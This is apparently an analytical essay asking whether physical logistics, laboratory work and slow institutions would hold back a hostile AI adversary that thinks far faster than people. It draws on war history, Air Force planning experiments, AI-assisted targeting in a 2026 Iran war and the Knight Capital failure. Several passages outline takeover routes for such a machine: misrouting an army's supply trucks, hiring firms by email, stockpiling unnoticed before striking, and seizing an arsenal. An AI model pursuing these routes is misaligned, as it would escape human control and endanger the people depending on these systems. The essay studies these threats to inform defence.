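Machine speed probably favours attack for now, because most software in use was written before machines could search code for flaws so quickly, and organisations are slow to install fixes. Defence could gain as software makers use the best available systems to search new and old code, but only if the repairs reach the computers that need them. Even if a machine writes a fix quickly, a hospital has to test it first and cannot restart its patient-record system in the middle of the day to install it.

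## Why supply, movement and experiments stay slow

Moving an army, building a factory or testing a drug takes a long time, and an adversary that thinks much faster than humans still has to wait for these steps. The durations for biology in this table come from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI might do. The duration for factories comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how fast technology might advance once AI can do research.

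| Step | Typical duration | The same wait at 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to a drone and back through a high-orbit satellite | 0.5 seconds | about 80 minutes |
| Truck convoy covering 300 km at 20 km/h | 15 hours | 17 years |
| Growing cells for an experiment | days to weeks | decades to centuries |
| Cargo ship crossing the Pacific | 2 to 3 weeks | 400 to 600 years |
| Experiment on animals | months | centuries to millennia |
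| Building a high-tech factory or power station | 1 to 3 years | 10,000 to 30,000 years |
| Experiment on people | often years | tens of thousands of years |

Even the shortest of these waits matters. A drone flying at 250 kilometres an hour covers about 35 metres in half a second, so a distant mind can't steer it between trees, however fast it thinks, and a program on board has to do it instead.

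### How an advance runs out of supplies

In the Second World War, an American division in action needed roughly 600 tonnes of fuel, ammunition, food and other supplies a day. Suppose a division needs the same amount today, and each of its trucks carries 5 tonnes and drives ten hours a day at 20 kilometres an hour. The division then needs 120 truckloads a day. If its depot is 300 kilometres away, a round trip takes three days, so it needs 360 trucks. If the depot is D kilometres away, these trucks can deliver 180,000/D tonnes a day, so at 600 kilometres they deliver only half of what the division uses.

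If the division advances 50 kilometres a day beyond the 300-kilometre mark, carrying three days' supplies, its daily shortage grows from 86 tonnes on the first day to 343 tonnes on the eighth. The reserve runs out that day, just before the division reaches the 700-kilometre mark. At that distance the trucks can bring 43 per cent of what it needs, and less in practice, because they also break down and burn fuel. The division would have stopped in the same place even if its staff had planned the whole advance in four seconds.

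Clausewitz explained why attackers tend to weaken as they advance. They leave troops behind to guard roads and besiege fortresses, lose others to battle and sickness, and move away from their supplies while the defender falls back towards its own. An attack reaches what he called the culminating point when the attacker has just enough strength left to defend what it has taken. He warned that an attacker that goes further usually meets a counterattack much heavier than the original attack.

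In late August 1944, General George Patton's tanks stopped near the Meuse for lack of fuel. The Allies had fuel in Normandy but too few ways to carry it several hundred kilometres forward. The German army in front of Patton had been in disorder, but it used the pause to organise a defence. Guderian had a shorter way to go in 1940, since the coast was only about 230 kilometres from Sedan. His side had already been held up in the Ardennes by a traffic jam of roughly that length.

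A fast planner would at least have a good idea of where its culminating point was, because it could work out what every unit was using and what every road could carry. It could then halt in time, which victorious generals often fail to do. This is a real advantage, though it comes from knowing when to stop rather than from moving faster.

### Where the bottleneck has moved in science

Researchers have begun to measure what happens when AI speeds up thinking but not physical work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

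The scientists came from online panels, so the survey may include too many heavy users of AI, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A growing backlog also has some benefit, because a laboratory with time to test ten hypotheses can probably pick better ones from fifty than from ten, though it still tests only ten.

The clearest case comes from Anthropic's new biology laboratory, where agents spent 21.5 hours searching a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins without human input, then filed 19 reports for people to review, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. One report described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene was beside a run of repeated DNA like the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing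 tool.

Anthropic's scientists found that the virus's repeats give rise to separate short RNA molecules, but they had not yet shown that the enzyme was active or what it was for. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), published on 23 September, still described the function as unknown when it was last revised on 28 October. By then, the wait to learn the function had lasted about 39 times as long as the search.

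Reading the data was the bottleneck before the agents' search. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that ordinary software finds only the features it has been programmed to look for, and that human experts can't inspect billions of sequences. The agents removed that bottleneck, and the next one was laboratory work. Like AlphaFold, the agents relied on data that other people had spent years collecting.

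Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much AI could increase research output, using 207,000 research sessions and an economic model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives the main results. If AI did everything except the physical work, it would multiply output by 15 to 16 in some computational fields, but only by three to four in biology, chemistry and materials science. Physical tasks take up about 40 per cent of researchers' time in those laboratory sciences. If these tasks went no faster, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 1/0.4, or 2.5 times. The model's figure is probably higher because it holds the budget constant, so a laboratory can use the money it saves on thinking to hire more people for the physical work. With AI as it was in autumn 2026, the model predicts that output would multiply by 1.96 in computing and 1.41 in chemistry.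 Nobody has observed any of these gains, and the model largely ignores the cost of equipment and materials.

Research with no physical step can move very fast. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, by DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a public table of 126 record-size networks that mathematicians have been improving for years. The table's log lists 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, covering 80 of the 126 entries. The burst came as AI systems for such problems arrived, but DeBardeleben doesn't claim to have proved that AI was responsible.

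DeBardeleben expects that when reasoning is plentiful, science will be short of well-chosen questions, access to the physical world, trustworthy checks and people with the authority to act. DeBardeleben accepts much of the objection that capable machines would also make choosing questions and checking results easy, but replies that no model can use a measurement that nobody has made.

### Two accounts of what holds intelligence back

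Amodei's essay lists five things that limit how much being smarter helps with a task. The AI systems he imagines work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

- The outside world moves at its own pace. Cells and animals take a certain time to grow, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Like Kelly, Amodei gives the example of physicists who need a particle collider.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that nobody can predict them far ahead.
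- People impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials and their own reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Chaos sharply limits how far ahead an adversary can forecast, even if it thinks 10,000 times faster than humans. Thinking faster doesn't make its measurements more accurate, and if forecast errors double every two days, even measurements 10,000 times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 27 days.

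Amodei has in mind AI systems that don't want to break laws or hurt people. The human constraints would hold back a hostile machine much less. It could skip the paperwork for a drug trial, but it would still have to wait to see how the drug affected the patients.

Amodei also thinks that, given time, intelligence gets around most of these limits. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his examples is CRISPR, which biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use to edit genes. If he is right, it took that long because nobody had the idea sooner. The example benefits from hindsight, though, because bacteria have many other curious features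 and nobody in 1990 could have known which one deserved such long study.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the world much more slowly, over decades, as electricity did. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, describes the stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into useful products, people adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each stage depends on the one before and also feeds back into it.

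In slides on the same argument, Narayanan writes that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so its progress depends on the pace of real-world use. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. He also mentions the electrification of factories, where owners who just replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

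The adoption figures in Narayanan's slides now look old. People were estimated to use generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, but nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues use AI every day. The historical argument is stronger, but it concerns how quickly people choose to use a technology, and an attacker does not need its victims to adopt anything.

Even so, two parts of the argument apply to an AI adversary. A machine that has never run a supply convoy would have to learn what goes wrong with one, and its learning would be limited by the convoys' speed of 20 kilometres an hour. And if adoption is slow, there will be fewer robots and automated factories for a hostile machine to take over.

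### What a fast mind can do with what already exists

A machine slowed by having to wait for trucks would have good reason to look for a plan that doesn't need them. To stop the division in the supply example, it could break into the division's supply system and send the 360 trucks to the wrong depot. That might take seconds, and the division could need days to recover because the trucks would have to drive back. Slow physical steps would then help the machine. This is probably the best reply to the view that logistics protects against a fast adversary. However, the attack works only where the opponent depends on computers the machine can reach, and it stops the division without putting another force in its place.

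A machine can also give instructions to people. Amodei imagines an AI system that runs experiments much as a professor does, by telling others what to do. With money and an email address, it could hire a freight company or a contract laboratory that already has staff and equipment, so it would not need its own factory. But it would still need people to cooperate, knowingly or not, and they would work at human speed.

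Better organisation can also shorten some of the slow steps. If each truck in the example had a second driver and ran for 20 hours a day, the same 360 trucks could supply the division at 600 kilometres instead of 300. A human quartermaster might well think of this, but a fast planner could search for a hundred such improvements while the first convoy was loading.

The same is true in a laboratory. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments limit the pace of research, AI can help design better ones by comparing more past results than any individual could. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could find suitable patients for clinical trials by reading their health records. If a trial spends one year recruiting patients and two years observing them, instant recruitment would save a third of the time. The two years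 of observation would remain unless researchers found an earlier sign of whether the treatment worked.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a formula for how far thought can make up for a shortage of equipment. In their model, the rate of technological progress is proportional to

(C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75

C is the amount of thinking and P is the amount of physical labour and equipment. The outer exponent accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If thinking increases 10,000-fold and physical labour and equipment stay the same, progress becomes about 126 times faster, at least until new ideas get harder to find. For a laboratory that spends 40 per cent of its time on physical work, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of about 2.5 times.

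The answers differ so much because thought can replace any amount of equipment under the formula, but none under Amdahl's law. Neither can be quite right. Over a decade, researchers have time to invent a method that avoids the slow experiment, so the formula may be closer. Within a week, they mostly have to use the methods and machines they already have. A war of a few weeks is closer to the second case, unless one side prepared for it long before.

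### What a machine would first have to acquire

An adversary can complete the slow steps before the conflict begins. A machine that nobody suspects can wait months for deliveries and strike when everything is in place, as the Germans did in 1940. Planning takes only computing time, but the machine also has to acquire stocks of fuel, weapons or robots, and somebody may notice the orders.

Running many slow steps at once also requires equipment. A thousand two-week experiments would take 38 years one after another, or two weeks side by side if a laboratory had room for all of them. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford whom Hall interviewed, says that today's automated laboratories mostly do certain kinds of chemistry, and that experiments with animals are much harder to automate. Automated laboratories are also very expensive. And if each experiment depends on the result of the last, five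 rounds take ten weeks no matter how many laboratories are available.

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this could matter a great deal. They think AI would more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. But they also consider a model in which extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. In that model, their conclusion is no longer clear, even with ten million times more research effort.

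A machine could get round most of these limits if it had an industry that could build more of itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several estimates of how fast such an industry could grow. In one, an automated factory takes two years to build another, and three-quarters of the factories are doing this at any time. The number of factories then grows 1.75 times every two years and doubles in about two and a half years. In another, a $100,000 robot works about five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year. It earns $250,000 a year, less perhaps $25,000 in running costs, so it pays for itself in under six months. Their upper extreme is a fruit fly population, which can double its mass in less than a week.

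The paper also mentions that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If every automated factory were built that fast, the first estimate would fall to about a year. The last column below shows how long 10,000 robots would take to become a billion, or how long the number of factories would take to grow by the same factor.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
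|---|---|---|
| Factories that take two years to build | 2.5 years | 41 years |
| Factories built as fast as Tesla's in Shanghai | 1 year | 17 years |
| Robots that pay for themselves | 6 months | 8 years |
| Fruit flies | 1 week | 4 months |

The factory estimates seem the most useful, since they start from how long people take to build things. The robot estimate measures how soon an investor would get the money back, which leaves out the time needed to mine copper and make motors. It also assumes that robots remain as valuable when there are a billion of them. Fruit flies show that physics permits very fast copying, but nobody has designed a machine that can do anything similar from raw materials. A very intelligent system might design one, but it would then have to build and test the first example with existing tools.

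People would have to do much of that early work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the first capable robots to need human builders, perhaps managed by AI, so growth would start fairly gradually. During that period a hostile machine would depend on people for parts, power and transport, so most of its speed advantage would be of little use. Those people could stop it by withholding supplies, if they understood in time what they were helping to build.

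## AI in military command and the pace of human institutions

Most of the people who might stop a hostile machine work in institutions such as military headquarters, cabinets and legislatures. Armed forces now use AI for some of the thinking that command requires. A few experiments and one large war offer evidence of what happens when planning speeds up but allies, lawyers and politicians take as long as before.

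### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). MilitarySpot describes what seems to have been the first, in which developers wrote software that recommended actions within limits such as the rules of engagement. The second, DASH 2, ran for two weeks in August in Las Vegas, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a given target.

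The developers first watched battle management crews work unaided, and the organisers later compared crews working with and without the AI tools. Henley reports for the Air Force, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

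A two-star general was more guarded. He told Breaking Defense (2025) that the software had generated attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all of them would have worked, so people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. If a tool produces 6,000 options and 70 per cent are valid, a person who spends 30 seconds on each option needs 50 hours to find the 1,800 that are not. A commander would more likely spend half an hour looking at the top three options for each problem and trust the software's ranking for the rest.

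In DASH 3, American, British and Canadian operators had the harder task of planning a course of action, such as a bomber's route to its target along with refuelling and the suppression of enemy air defences. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that evaluators considered 48 per cent of their plans workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the humans.

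These figures compare the best tool with typical human performance, and the official account omits figures for the weaker tools. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays themselves. Even so, at least one tool was faster and better than the staff at this task.

DASH tested planning, but a real strike also needs approval. If a commander, a lawyer and an ally take a total of an hour to approve a plan, cutting the planning from 19 minutes to one shortens the whole process from 79 minutes to 61, which makes it 1.3 times as fast.

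### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, relied on the Maven Smart System, a program from the data company Palantir that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports. Senior American officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Particle News quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, as saying that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets, and that humans gave final approval.

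Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes. The role of Anthropic's Claude is less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, or about one every minute and a half. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to flag points of interest. These accounts could describe the same process, but they differ on how close Claude came to choosing what to bomb.

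The figure of 1,000 is a count of suggestions, so it doesn't establish how many targets American forces hit that day, and it doesn't show how much of the pace came from AI. Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter to the defence secretary about "preselected lists of targets" for the initial strikes. People had evidently done part of the work before the war began, as the Germans had before May 1940.

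### The school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, about an hour after the bombing began, according to The Washington Post (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles. It reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, though other counts are 168 or more. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The American military's preliminary investigation also found the United States responsible for the strike.

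The building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Air Force Times cites an analysis of satellite images in which a wall appears between the building and the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed a separate entrance and a playground. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. One analyst had raised concerns as early as 2019. The database entry had therefore been wrong for about ten years when Maven processed it.

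Most of what is known about the next step comes from anonymous sources. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (Ardent, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on interviews with people involved in the military's internal review. They said that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that software had ordered or carried out the attack.

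Other sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, for reasons of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) explains that these warnings were built into the software staff used to prepare the targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

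The outdated record and the use of American missiles are well documented, while the evidence for Maven's recommendation and the bypassed warnings comes from consistent but anonymous accounts. Critics infer that faster targeting caused the deaths, but a slower process could have made the same mistake from the same record. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

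Faster targeting makes mistakes harder to catch if the number of people checking stays the same. In Airwars' fictional story *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against a man, and skips some of it. At that pace, one person would need 50 hours to review 1,000 targets. Spending an hour on each would take 1,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 125 people.

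Careful checking therefore doesn't have to delay a campaign, since many people can check different targets at once and can start early. Newser reports that American procedure calls for another check in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The United States and Israel chose the day this war began, so Iran's decision speed did not force anyone to hurry that morning. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require. A check seems to have been feasible, since the school had its own website.

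Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab accounts give some support to this warning. If a person approves a target by relying on the same faulty record that the software used, the approval adds time but no new information.

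### The question that reviewers cannot divide up

Some decisions take longer because they concern the whole campaign. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, while a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. A lawful strike may still split an alliance or anger a country whose help will be needed for a peace settlement.

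A hundred lawyers can check ten targets each, but policy advisers can't divide up the question of whether an ally will accept the strikes so neatly, because the ally may tolerate any one of them but not all of them together. Somebody has to consider the whole list and probably talk to the ally, whose government will want to consult its own people. Software could help predict the ally's reaction, but the ally would still have to give its own consent.

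Summers concludes that armed forces cannot keep their present form of human oversight while targeting at machine speed, and wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements humans should still make. This seems sensible, though governments may find it easier to agree on a general rule in peacetime than to apply it to a thousand targets on the first day of a war.

### What an enemy has to do before a war ends

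The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders. The war did not end quickly, which suggests that command paralysis alone is not enough to decide a war. The two sides signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end the fighting, but Brennan (2026) reported in *Iran live updates* on 7 December that they were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first. An American naval blockade was in force, and Iran was still claiming attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

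Iran also had a new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, whose stencilled portrait appears in a photograph of a Tehran street in The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026). *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite heightened diplomatic efforts* (Hafezi, 2026) reports that talks through Qatar in early November ended without a breakthrough and that a senior Iranian official said a deal was far off.

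By mid-November President Trump had come to believe that more bombing would not change the outcome and might provoke Iranian attacks on energy installations in the Gulf. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul, 2026) reports that he was counting on the blockade instead. Iran's leaders also thought time favoured them, partly because Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections. Each side was waiting for the other to give in, and software that drafts target lists in minutes could do little to shorten the wait.

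Even a side that decides much faster than its enemy has trouble ending a war quickly, because the losing side has to learn what it has lost, agree to give in, and get its forces to obey. Japan needed more than a week for this in August 1945. Tokyo lost contact with Hiroshima on the morning of the 6th, and a Japanese physicist who reached the city two days later confirmed that the bomb had been atomic. On the 9th the Soviet Union attacked. Japan's leaders were still arguing about terms when they heard that a second bomb had hit Nagasaki, and the emperor had to break the deadlock.

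The government accepted the Allied terms on the 14th. That night a group of officers seized the palace grounds in a failed attempt to stop the emperor's surrender broadcast. The emperor then sent members of his family to the armies overseas to make sure they laid down their arms. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack mattered more. Either way, dropping the second bomb a day sooner would not have spared Japan any of these steps.

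Paralysing an enemy can delay its surrender. A government whose leaders are dead or out of contact takes longer to learn what has happened, and may have nobody with the authority to accept terms. If commanders cannot reach their troops, they also cannot order a ceasefire. The collapse Boyd described suits an attacker who intends to take prisoners and occupy the ground, but it is a poor way to get a government to sign terms.

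The Iran war is weak evidence about speed in general. Slower targeting might have gone worse for the Americans, but nobody can rerun the war to find out, and Iran's ability to threaten shipping and oil would have mattered at any pace. The argument from consent also applies only when an attacker needs the other side's agreement, as Trump did because only Iran could make the concessions he wanted on its nuclear programme. A hostile AI system might well just want to destroy something or take control of it, which doesn't require anybody's agreement.

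### When a fast attacker finishes first

Against such an attacker, slow institutions are a danger to the people who depend on them.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Software drafting a plan in DASH 3 | under 1 minute |
| First reports of the military's preliminary finding on Minab | 11 days |
| A memorandum between the United States and Iran | 3 to 4 months |
| The Pentagon's published findings on Minab | none after nearly 8 months |
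| Correcting the school's entry in the targeting database | not done after about 10 years |

Some of these delays were deliberate. An American official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school site. Officials reportedly planned to withhold the findings until after the midterms, and Congress could do little to hurry them. Within two weeks of the strike, 46 senators and more than 120 members of the House had written to ask about it, and in October a congressman was still asking when the findings would be published.

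An institution's response time is the time it takes to notice an event, decide what to do and carry out the decision. If an attacker can finish something irreversible in less time than that, the institution cannot stop it, however strong it is.

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 acted at human speed, yet their attack was over before the regional air-defence headquarters received permission to shoot down hijacked aircraft. The first aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8.46 a.m., and the fourth and last crashed in Pennsylvania at 10.03. Permission had to come from the White House and reached the headquarters at 10.31. Officers there did not pass it on to the fighter pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it.

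Legislatures are even slower. American law lets a president keep forces in combat for about 60 days without Congress's approval, on the assumption that the war will still be going on when Congress votes. An adversary thinking at 10,000 times human speed would have more than 1,600 subjective years to think in those 60 days. It would still have to wait for trucks to move supplies and factories to make them, but an attack that needed neither could be over before any congressional committee met to discuss it.

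### Deciding in advance

An institution can respond faster by making decisions in advance. Suppose a government needs 10 minutes to notice an attack, two hours to assemble its ministers and agree on a response, and 20 minutes to carry it out. An attacker who needs one hour will succeed. If the ministers have already authorised a duty officer to act, the response takes half an hour and the attacker fails.

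Delegation removes only the time spent deciding. Many attacks on computer networks go undiscovered for two weeks, and saving two hours after that would shorten the response by less than 1 per cent. The officer also needs to recognise the event from a description written in advance. Automated air defences can fire without human approval because, as Summers says, they work in a narrow range of situations and within limits that people have set. It is easier to write a rule for an object approaching a ship at twice the speed of sound than for an AI system quietly gaining influence over a military's suppliers.

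British prime ministers write to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines soon after taking office, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister can take days over the letter, and even the fastest attack cannot interrupt the decision, because it has already been made and stored in a safe on the submarine. The arrangement works because the destruction of the government is a simple condition to state, though the commander would still have to be sure that it had happened.

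A delegated response should also be easy to undo, since the officer will sometimes be wrong. Disconnecting a power station's control room from the internet for an hour does little harm, so its operators can do it on slight evidence. Few governments would let an officer order the bombing of a foreign data centre on the same evidence. An opponent who learns what triggers a response can also provoke it on purpose. If both sides hand their responses to machines, the machines may escalate a conflict that nobody wanted.

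People sometimes act without delegated authority. At about 9.45 on the morning of the hijackings, the manager of the national air-traffic command centre ordered every aircraft over the United States to land. Nobody had planned for such an order, and he gave it without asking his superiors. The order worked because his judgement was good, as Guderian's had been when he disobeyed. He could also have cancelled it if he had been wrong, which is not possible with a shoot-down.

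### Responding without a centre

The only people who stopped a hijacked aircraft from reaching its target that day were passengers with no official role. Their aircraft, the fourth, had left late, and they learned by telephone that other hijackers had flown into buildings. For decades the standard advice had been to cooperate and wait for negotiations. The passengers talked it over, abandoned that advice, and attacked the hijackers 29 minutes after the hijacking began. Their change of approach is as good an example of reorientation as any in Boyd's briefings.

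They did not have to wait for a headquarters to understand the situation, because they had the news, a strong reason to act and a task within their own power. A society has millions of small groups that can respond this way. A faster adversary may act before a cabinet can decide, but a village that keeps its own well and a ship's captain who turns away from a dangerous port only have to keep up with their own surroundings.

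Iran may have benefited from a similar arrangement. Years before the war, its Revolutionary Guards had reorganised into provincial commands that could fight on if they lost contact with Tehran. Iran's forces kept fighting after many of their commanders were killed on the first day, but the country's size and its surviving missiles and drones may explain this as much as the forces' organisation does.

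Dispersal protects people from the loss of their leaders, but not of the systems they share. Homes, shops and hospitals in thousands of towns may depend on the same electricity grid and payment system. The Slammer worm needed no central target because tens of thousands of separately owned computers had the same flaw. A dispersed society resists a fast attack best when its parts differ and can manage alone for a while, but modern economies have mostly become more uniform and interdependent to save money.

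Small groups can withhold supplies from a hostile machine, but unlike a government, they can't recall an army or negotiate with another country. An adversary that took control of a national arsenal would not have to stop every village from acting.

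## How speed multiplies its owner's errors

A fast attacker makes mistakes too. The number of mistakes a side makes in an hour is the number of actions it takes multiplied by the chance that each one is wrong. A machine that acts 1,000 times as often as a person, and is a tenth as likely to be wrong each time, still makes 100 times as many mistakes, and people have less time to notice each one before the next.

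### Waiting for more evidence

Psychologists explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with evidence-accumulation models. In these models, a person choosing between two answers gathers noisy evidence until one answer leads the other by a set amount, called the threshold. A lower threshold gives faster answers and more mistakes. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* describes the best-known version, the drift diffusion model, as a special case of a statistically optimal test.

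Suppose a commander wants to know whether an enemy column is heading north or south. A report arrives every ten minutes, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of being right. The commander acts once one answer is k reports ahead of the other. The chance of choosing wrongly is then

1 / (1 + (0.7/0.3)^k)

| Lead required (k) | Average wait | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 10 minutes | 30% |
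| 2 reports | 34 minutes | 16% |
| 3 reports | 64 minutes | 7% |
| 5 reports | 2 hours | 1.4% |

People do seem to move their thresholds this way. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* describes an experiment in which the fitted threshold was about a quarter higher when people were told to be accurate than when they were told to be fast. In the fitted model, evidence keeps building up after the choice, so a person can lose confidence in a decision they just made, but this is useful only if they can still reverse it.

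The best threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* measures performance as correct answers per unit of time. In its experiment, fixed pauses totalling 0.8 seconds separated the questions, and each mistake added another 1.8 seconds. Suppose a quick player answers in 0.4 seconds and is right 80 per cent of the time, while a careful player takes 0.7 seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. The careful player gets about 36 right answers a minute and the quick one 31. Without the penalty for mistakes, the quick player gets 40 and the careful one 38. A hacker who loses almost nothing when an exploit fails is in much the same position as the quick player without the penalty, but a general whose mistake could start a war should be far more careful.

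A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster can escape the trade-off when the evidence comes from its own reasoning. If each report in the example were a separate check of a calculation that took a person ten minutes, the two hours would shrink to 0.7 seconds. The machine would be faster and more accurate than a person who made only one check. But if the evidence comes from a scout's reports, the machine has to wait the full two hours, as a person would.

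The faster adversary might still get more out of each report. If it could read reports well enough to be right 80 per cent of the time instead of 70, waiting for a lead of three would cut the chance of error to 1.5 per cent after an average of 48 minutes. Deciding 2.5 times faster is a real advantage, but it is far smaller than the 10,000-fold advantage in thinking speed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

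On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when it had bought or sold enough shares to complete a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

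In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work, and nobody did.

When the market opened at 9.30 a.m., seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. A clerk who made the same mistake by hand, at one trade every ten seconds, would have completed 270 trades in that time.

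Knight's staff had several chances to stop the unwanted trading sooner. From about 8.01 a.m. an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop trading. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted almost at once. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

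Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg on those servers as well. Boyd expected people to make this sort of mistake when events move too fast for them to understand, though here the cause was Knight's own software rather than an opponent.

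The SEC concluded that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The previous October, one of Knight's trading desks had used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask whether its other systems could fail in a similar way.

### When two fast systems react to each other

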